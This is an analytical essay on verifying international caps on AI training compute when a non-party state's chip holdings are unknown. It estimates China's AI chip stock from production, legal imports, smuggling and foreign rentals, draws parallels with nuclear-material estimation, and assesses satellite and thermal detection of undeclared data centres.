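# Verifying limits on AI compute or capability when the capacity of states outside the agreement is unknown

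## Caps, parties and non-parties

An international cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement in which states promise to limit the number of specialised AI chips they own, the amount of computation they use to build one AI system, or what the finished system can do. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. Any such cap binds only the states that join, while the danger may come from a state that stayed out. Earlier negotiators faced the same problem with battleships, nuclear missiles and chemical weapons.

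Suppose two states, A and B, promise not to train any AI system with more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training is the stage when a developer builds a system by adjusting it using very large amounts of data. A and B open their data centres to each other's inspectors. A third state, C, has been buying AI chips for years and will not say how many it has. On a rough calculation, C would need most of a year to reach A and B's limit with 1,000 chips, but only about three days with 100,000.

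A and B are the parties to this agreement, meaning states that have accepted its obligations. C has not accepted them, so it is a non-party whether it refused an invitation or never got one.

### Three questions about one agreement

Discussions of how to verify AI agreements often conflate three questions: whether the parties, A and B, are complying with the cap, how much compute or capability C, a state outside the agreement, has, and whether A and B would still want the cap if they knew what C has.

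The question about A and B has had most of the attention. Both have consented to checks, so researchers can design inspections, cameras, power meters and chips that record their own use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), both at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose. They found that the proposals' drafters concentrate on preventing the misuse of chips already under monitoring, and give less thought to tracking new chips or finding undeclared ones.

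An undeclared data centre could be in A as easily as in C, and the search for it would be much the same. If it were found in A, it would be a breach and B could invoke the treaty, whereas C is not a party and would have breached nothing.

Whether A and B would still want the cap depends on why they wanted it, and more facts about C will not settle that. If they fear an accident in their own laboratories, a cap helps somewhat whatever C has. If each mainly fears that the other will pull ahead, C matters once it is close enough to overtake both. If they think a system above the ceiling would endanger everyone wherever it was built, a single training run in C could defeat the arrangement. Two governments might sign the same text for different reasons and then react differently to the same news about C. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what anybody does next.

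The answer also determines how much A and B have to find out. If they would keep the cap as long as C had fewer than, say, 20,000 chips, they only need to rule out that it has 20,000 or more, which is much easier than counting its chips.

### What C is free to do

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. So C cannot violate the agreement between A and B, however many chips it buys. It does not have to declare its holdings to them or admit their inspectors.

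This is hard to reconcile with a principle on which Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis, that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. The principle seems right about what would make a cap secure, but C's chips are capacity of this kind, and A and B cannot bring them under control by signing an agreement with each other. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and sovereignty problems and consider only technical feasibility. That is a reasonable scope for a paper, but it leaves out the main difficulty with a non-party, which is getting its consent.

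Article 34 does not restrict what A and B do themselves. They can monitor C by satellite, refuse to sell it chips (as in some draft AI treaties), or write into their agreement that the ceiling lifts if C exceeds it.

### Uncounted, concealing and unmeasured outsiders

C's silence can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

An uncounted outsider is a state whose forces other governments know fairly well but leave out of the treaty's totals. Britain and France were uncounted outsiders in the nuclear arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Better satellites would not have helped much, because the two sides disagreed over whether the totals should allow for British and French nuclear weapons, which everyone knew about.

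A state outside the agreement may know its own capacity but conceal it. In 1938, for example, Japan refused to disclose the size of the battleships it was building. The parties to the agreement then have to estimate the state's capacity from intelligence and traces in trade and production, and by inferring what the refusal means.

Nobody has a figure for an unmeasured outsider's capacity, perhaps not even its own government. This case is easy to overlook because warships and missiles belong to states, which generally know how many they own. Most AI chips belong to companies, which resell them and rent them out across borders. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone is hiding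 them. A census might resolve much of the uncertainty, and C might even help conduct one.

These positions can change. Before A and B sign an agreement, the number of chips in C is only of commercial interest. Once they sign, C may be able to use their uncertainty about that number as leverage in negotiations or as a deterrent, so a government that had never counted its chips could have a reason to count them and keep the result secret. A and B could also push a state into hiding its capacity by treating it as though it were already doing so, when its capacity has simply not been measured.

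### What a cap limits

A cap on chip stocks limits what a state or company may hold, and can be set as a number of chips or as total computing speed in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. A cap on training runs limits the total FLOP a developer may use to train one system, regardless of how quickly it uses them. Both are compute caps. A capability cap limits what a system may be able to do, such as help design a pathogen, regardless of how much computation it took to build.

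A capability cap would limit what people actually worry about, but a tester can apply it only to a system that already exists, and only with access to that system, which C has no duty to grant. Computation is a popular proxy for capability because developers have generally needed more of it to build more capable systems, and they can estimate the total for a training run before they start. It also depends on chips, which are physical objects with very few makers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that one firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits.

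However, compute becomes a less accurate proxy for capability as methods improve, because developers need less of it to reach a given capability. A ceiling fixed at 10^25 FLOP therefore permits more capable systems every year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined specify numerical caps. These are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The other four cover verification methods and don't specify a cap. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate them.

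| Proposal | No training run above | No computing speed above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | none given | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

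Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower cap on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. This cap matters if someone can improve a finished model with little compute.

The strict limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. The limits on speed do a separate job, which is to buy time. A data centre running at exactly the speed that Miotti and colleagues allow would need a little over three years to reach their ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's speed limit, ten times higher, it would need about 116 days. (Both figures are simple division and come from neither proposal.)

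### From chips to days

A and B cannot see a training run inside C. At best they can estimate how many chips C has and work out how long those chips would take to reach a given compute threshold. That time is the total FLOP in the run divided by the number of chips and by the useful FLOP per second of each chip. If an H100 delivers 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 100,000 of them deliver 4 x 10^19, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The other entries are calculated the same way.

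| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

The speed is an assumption. If the true speed is half as high, every time in the table doubles. That would matter to an inspector but hardly changes the overall comparison, since the times range from hours to decades. Assuming that all the chips work on one run without interruption is a bigger simplification. If C's 100,000 chips sit in thirty buildings with poor connections between them, C may not be able to use them together on one run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that obstacle to shrink as developers learn to train over slower connections.

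The stricter the cap, the smaller the unknown stock of chips that could undo it. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, A and B can ignore a stock of 10,000 chips in C for years. With a cap of 10^24, the same stock gets C past the cap in three days, and 1,000 chips would do it in a month. Data centres of that size are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even when nobody is trying to hide.

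That does not show that the lenient caps are better. Scher and colleagues may be right that the cap should be low, and a cap can include a safety margin, so C could exceed it without yet having built anything dangerous. But the choice of cap also determines how well the parties need to know C.

### The US-China talks of 2026

A cap would most obviously need the consent of China and the United States. In 2026 they began to talk about AI, though not about caps. They held their first dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super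 intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Neither side was looking for a limit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that before the September meeting President Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The claim about China's position is Trump's, but China's official account of the agreement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is at least consistent with it. That account covers the incident channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and does not mention slowing down.

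Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described the next steps in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises them as sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel, while continuing to compete. Neither step commits anyone to slower development, and neither would show one government how many chips the other has.

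Even the alert channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. A government can hardly disclose what its companies have not told it, so a declaration of chips would also depend on company reports.

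Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails", a change of tone from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge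 of military AI*. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and would not restrict chip stocks or training runs.

The formal November round of the dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the round's date as 27 November, and no result from it is publicly known.

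## Counting a non-party's chips from production and trade

If C won't say how many chips it has, A and B can try to work out how many it has obtained. Few factories make AI chips, listed companies report their sales, and customs offices record at least some of what crosses a border. Adding up the chips that went into C and subtracting those that left or broke gives an estimate without anyone having to find a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find and that several sites can share one training run, while the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor. But they mostly had in mind states that let inspectors count the chips at the start, whereas nearly every figure for a non-party is an estimate.

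### The stock equation

The account for one period, usually a year, is:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − failures − retirements

Retirements are working chips that their owner has taken out of service. Suppose C starts the year with 50,000 chips, makes 20,000, imports 30,000 legally and smuggles in 10,000. It exports 5,000, another 2,000 fail, and it retires 3,000. It ends the year with 100,000. That total becomes the next year's opening stock, so an error in one year's count carries over into the next.

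C might also rent 40,000 chips in another country. These go on a separate line because the owner or the host government could cut off C's access. They still matter because C can train a system on them.

All the entries have to be in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing the number of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision arithmetic) that a chip can do per second by the figure for an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers have bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were made to comply with US export rules. Those chips come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. An H100-equivalent is therefore a better unit for a cap on training than for a cap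 on use.

For AI chips, the first opening stock hardly matters. ChinaTalk's count starts with Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. About 198,000 A100s went to China, equivalent to only 62,000 H100s, and older chips were weaker still.

### The world total and its unknown owners

Of the 20.2 million units in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to large companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the H20s in China alone would exceed 1.12 million if each physical chip counted as one unit. China's share of the total also fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of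 2025. The number of physical chips without a known owner could therefore be larger or smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten's totals suggest, depending on the chip models.

Epoch AI estimates chip counts mostly from revenue. It divides a chip maker's revenue by the average chip price to get the number sold, then splits the sales among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI compares those estimates with what the companies say they spend on equipment.

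Outsiders can estimate the chip count of a company that wants investors to know its size far more precisely than that of a secretive state. CoreWeave, a US firm that rents out AI chips, published both its chip count and its power capacity for 2024, when it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 it published only power figures, but Epoch AI could use that ratio, adjusted for newer chip models, to estimate how many chips it had added. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 811,000 and 866,000.

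Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the 3.36 million chips with other owners, but many belong to small cloud companies or government-sponsored data-centre projects and are not suspicious. The group probably also includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale to a server assembler or small cloud firm before they were diverted. An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's total should subtract them from this group, so that the world total stays at 20.2 million.

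The 1.12 million figure for China also underestimates what is in the country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind the figures, excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China but not those of smaller Chinese makers. ChinaTalk counts nine of these makers, including Alibaba and Baidu, and estimates their chips at about 204,000 H100-equivalents. These chips account for most of the gap between Epoch AI's 1.12 million and ChinaTalk's total of 1.36 million for legal imports and domestic production.

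### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest term to estimate because the sellers publish accounts. Nvidia designed several models for China, so its revenue from them is a close measure of Chinese purchases. China's share of A100 sales is harder to estimate because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide. ChinaTalk estimates total legal imports at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

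Timing causes smaller errors. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. At the end of 2025, Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that isn't included in any owner's total.

The H200, a more powerful chip that Washington has agreed to license for export to China, is the main uncertainty for 2026. Nvidia had shipped none under the new licences by January. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites reports that each customer may buy at most 75,000. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so ten customers using their full allowance would add about 750,000 H100-equivalents. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, still called successful shipments "highly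 uncertain" in August. The entry for 2026 could therefore be close to zero, and an estimate based on the licences would include chips that may never be delivered.

### Domestic production

An AI chip needs a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations) and memory to supply it with data. A packaging plant joins the two. A state cannot make more chips than its scarcest component allows, so an analyst can estimate how many chips each component would allow and use the lowest number as the ceiling.

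For China, logic die production sets a very high ceiling on the number of AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei's Ascend, the main Chinese AI chip, needed at most 20,000 of them in SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for the Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

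High-bandwidth memory gives a much lower ceiling. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI built up an estimate for 2026 from the memory available:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

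That makes 1.5 million units, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those units are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year would be equivalent to about 23 million.

The table also shows how a ceiling of this kind can fail. Half the units use a chip that Huawei designed around slower memory, so an analyst who assumed that every Ascend needed high-bandwidth memory would have missed them. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends, and memory bought in one year went into chips made in another. A teardown of a 910C showed that its logic dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. An estimate based on SMIC's wafers would have left out chips with those dies.

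Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. But Epoch's figure of 750,000 for the 950PR also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so the two totals rest partly on the same information and their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had made a total of 904,000 H100-equivalents by about the end of 2025, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Some of the range comes from uncertainty about unit counts, but more comes from converting those units to H100-equivalents. The chips may also perform worse in practice than on paper. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia.

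### Smuggled imports

Smuggled chips don't appear in published accounts, so the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases (CNAS, 2025). It estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025 using two approaches. The first counts diversion, meaning chips that leave legitimate trade. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, but explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, reporters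 found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equal to only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 300,000 chips in known cases were 80% of the total, the total would be 375,000; if they were 10%, it would be 3 million, before any discount for false allegations or chips that never arrived. The result therefore depends heavily on whether chip smuggling is detected about as often as tax evasion and corporate fraud, which nobody really knows.

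Epoch AI estimates the second side, resale inside China, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then allowing for buyers who bypass the market. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips each.

| Cumulative to end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 180,000 | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
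| Resale | 230,000 | 700,000 | 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |

The two estimates describe the same chips, first as they leave legitimate trade and later as they go on sale in China. Adding the estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, would count most of the chips twice. Epoch AI blends them instead, but this may narrow the range more than the evidence justifies, because several cases appear in both estimates. Epoch AI cannot tell how far the Supermicro servers overlap with the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025.

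ChinaTalk's middle value is lower, at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The results are compatible, but the three estimates are not really independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. ChinaTalk also counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI converted them to 103,000 to allow for older models among them.

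One news story can change these figures substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. But customs offices classify servers, not the chips inside them, and two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but it is not a count of smuggled chips.

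### Exports, failures and retirements

Exports and chip failures, which reduce the stock, have received much less attention. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China and sets them at zero. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. At a hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year, China would lose 100,000 chips annually from a stock of two million, which is more than half the gap between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of legal imports.

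A and B should probably leave these losses out until someone has evidence for them. If they fear underestimating C's chip count, an estimate that assumes no losses errs on the safe side. But they shouldn't treat it as a best guess, especially after several years, when the oldest chips have started to fail or are no longer worth the electricity they use.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting chips is legal under current US rules and leaves few public traces. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100s per B200, this one contract covers 37,500 H100-equivalents.

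King estimated that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million sold worldwide and removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US developers use left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners reduced that to 9 million. The upper bound counts all the chips available for anyone to rent, so the true figure would be close to it only if Chinese firms rented nearly all of them. King thinks the true figure is near the lower bound.

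ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. It estimated about 1.03 million chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay seems unlikely to prevent them, since a developer can send the data once and run the training entirely at the foreign site. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia.

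It is easy to count a chip twice. Nvidia's checks did not find 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. An analyst who enters all 136,000 as chips for rent in Malaysia, and also enters those 50,000 as smuggled to China, counts the 50,000 twice. Double counting can also happen between countries. A chip that an American company owns and ByteDance rents belongs in the US total for ownership and the Chinese total for use, so adding those totals together would count it twice.

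### Low, middle and high values

The table combines ChinaTalk's figures with Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling. The numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents as of about the end of 2025, with no deduction for losses.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domestic production | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Smuggled imports | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
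| In China, adding each column | 1.25 | 2.02 | 3.27 |
| In China, if errors are independent | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rented abroad | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| In China and rented, adding each column | 1.85 | 3.05 | 5.07 |
| In China and rented, if errors are independent | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Adding up the middle column gives a reasonable approximation, but adding up either of the other two is a mistake. Each high value has about a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four terms exceed their high values is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The sum of the high values is therefore far less likely than any one of them.

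A rough way to combine independent errors is to square each term's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. For chips in China, the upward distances are 0.11, 0.20 and 0.94 million, which combine to 0.97 million and give a high value of about 3.0 million. The same method gives a low value of about 1.5 million. These are approximations, since smuggling in particular has a long upper tail.

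ChinaTalk seems to have made this mistake in its estimate of 2.8 million for everything in China or rented abroad. The ends of its 90% range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, match the sums of its four low values and its four high values. If the errors were independent, its figures would give a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The terms may not be entirely independent. A wrong conversion to H100-equivalents would shift several of them in the same direction and widen the range. Tighter border checks could instead narrow it by pushing buyers from smuggling to renting, so that an overestimate of one term goes with an underestimate of the other. An analyst should say which of these links the model includes.

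Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty about the number of chips inside China. If A and B learned that exactly 660,000 chips had been smuggled, the range would shrink from 1.5–3.0 million to about 1.7–2.2 million. If they instead learned China's exact domestic production, the range would still be about 1.6–3.0 million. Rented chips add nearly as much uncertainty as smuggled ones, but cloud companies have the records that would resolve it, and many of those companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

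The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from demand. In it, another analyst estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got a median of 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging because the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. However, the second analyst admits that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and with ranges this wide, matching medians involve some luck.

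An official Chinese speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, also put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second). The figure was quoted without the precision of the operations. It equals about 800,000 H100s if they are 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 does half as fast. The 16-bit total falls inside the range in the table.

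The count soon goes out of date. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would raise the middle estimate for chips in China from about 2.0 million to 2.9 million, not counting any H200s or further smuggled chips.

This evidence is enough to show that China has millions of H100-equivalents, not tens of millions, but it is too imprecise to police a low cap. The range for chips in China is 1.5 million wide, and that many H100s running together could do 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks. A hidden stock of 100,000 would be too small to detect within that range.

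### Estimating plutonium and enriched uranium

Outside analysts have faced a similar problem with nuclear-armed states, which seldom say how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they hold. The analysts estimated both from the plants that make them.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons, and the amount depends mainly on how much heat the reactor produces. The reactors that states have typically used for weapons material make a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A 100-megawatt reactor that runs 70% of the year therefore makes about 23 kilograms a year. If outsiders can judge a reactor's power from its size and cooling system, they can calculate the most plutonium it could have made since it started. To estimate how much it actually made, they also need to know how often the operator shut it down. The calculation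 also misses any reactor they have not found.

Analysts could also check plutonium production by measuring krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when a plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. The gas has a half-life of almost 11 years and hardly reacts with anything, so it accumulates and spreads through the atmosphere. During the Cold War, they measured the amount in the air, subtracted the known releases from Western plants, and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union. The same subtraction leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the big companies in Epoch AI's data, and both estimates have the same weakness, because any error in the known part ends up in the remainder. Civilian plants also release krypton-85 and can easily mask a small military programme, and spent fuel in storage releases very little of the gas.

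Krypton-85 can't be used to estimate production of enriched uranium, because enrichment plants do not dissolve spent fuel. Analysts have to start from capacity instead. Enrichers measure their output in separative work units, and it takes roughly 200 of these to turn natural uranium into one kilogram of weapons-grade material. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year could make about 25 kilograms, or it could use the same capacity to make fuel for power stations.

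Making AI chips releases no gas that mixes through the atmosphere and lets observers estimate the world's total output, as producing plutonium does and enriching uranium does not. SMIC's advanced production lines can make phone processors as well as Ascends, so their capacity gives A and B an upper limit in the tens of millions of chips but no direct evidence of how much of that capacity Huawei used.

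## Searching for undeclared data centres

Even with a count of C's chips, A and B wouldn't know where the chips are. They could all be in one large data centre, ready for a big training run, or spread across many small sites. Finding the sites would show which, and would also test the count, because a large data centre that matches no known purchases means the count missed some chips. C doesn't have to declare anything, so an undeclared data centre there is one that A and B don't know about.

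A method's detection floor is the smallest site it finds reliably. Satellite imagery is the main method that works without C's permission, and its floor seems to be around 10,000 H100-equivalents if C isn't trying to hide the site.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. When Epoch AI maps large AI data centres, it looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and the substations that supply the site in satellite images. It often finds the address in a document such as a building permit, then uses the images to confirm the site and follow its construction.

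Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips this way. It was looking only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more. But it also had favourable conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the project as tracking construction within the United States, where companies announce their data centres and local authorities publish permits. Even so, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites that no news story or database mentions. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together have significant computing power.

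The floor of 10,000 H100s is for recognising a data centre in an image, so it is consistent with the warning about finding 100 MW sites, which hold about 100,000. An analyst already looking at the right image can probably recognise a 10 MW data centre, but may never look at that image without a lead.

Koopmanschap and Barten used equipment makers' designs and American building statistics to work out what such an analyst would see for data centres of three sizes. They took the last column, the number of data centres worldwide with at least that much power, from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim.

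| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment | Data centres this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | rows of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | mostly much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | no direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

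The largest of the three stands out because its cooling equipment, a row of towers, is unusually large for the building. Ten thousand H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Cooling towers are only economical for data centres above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site generally has none. It uses long, box-shaped chillers on the roof or the ground, which look like those at a hospital. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with no distinguishing external features. In a country where small factories often have cooling towers, the towers would be a weaker sign of a large data centre.

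### The evidence for a 10 MW floor

Koopmanschap and Barten took the 10 MW figure largely from one experiment. In 2025 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university's computing cluster.

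Those four were also the only sites in the sample below 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest site the classifier can detect could be 4 MW or 9 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. If there were 30, a classifier that misses nearly 10% of such sites would still have a 5% chance of finding them all. The sample also included only sites that someone had already identified and labelled, so the result may not hold for sites that someone meant to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

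The classifier's floor is also a level of electrical power, so the number of chips it corresponds to will change. If a B200, which counts as 2.5 H100s, needs 1.5 times as much power as an H100, a 10 MW site filled with B200s holds the equivalent of almost 17,000 H100s. Even if A and B kept the same satellites and analysts, the amount of computing capacity they miss would grow with each generation of chips.

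### Heat

Thermal cameras can record a data centre's heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, an advertisement for its satellite images, claims that the images show when a data centre starts operating. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, another monitoring company, describes a test with a drone. Ordinary photographs showed cooling units installed on the roof of a new data centre, but thermal images showed that the units were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the site wasn't running yet.

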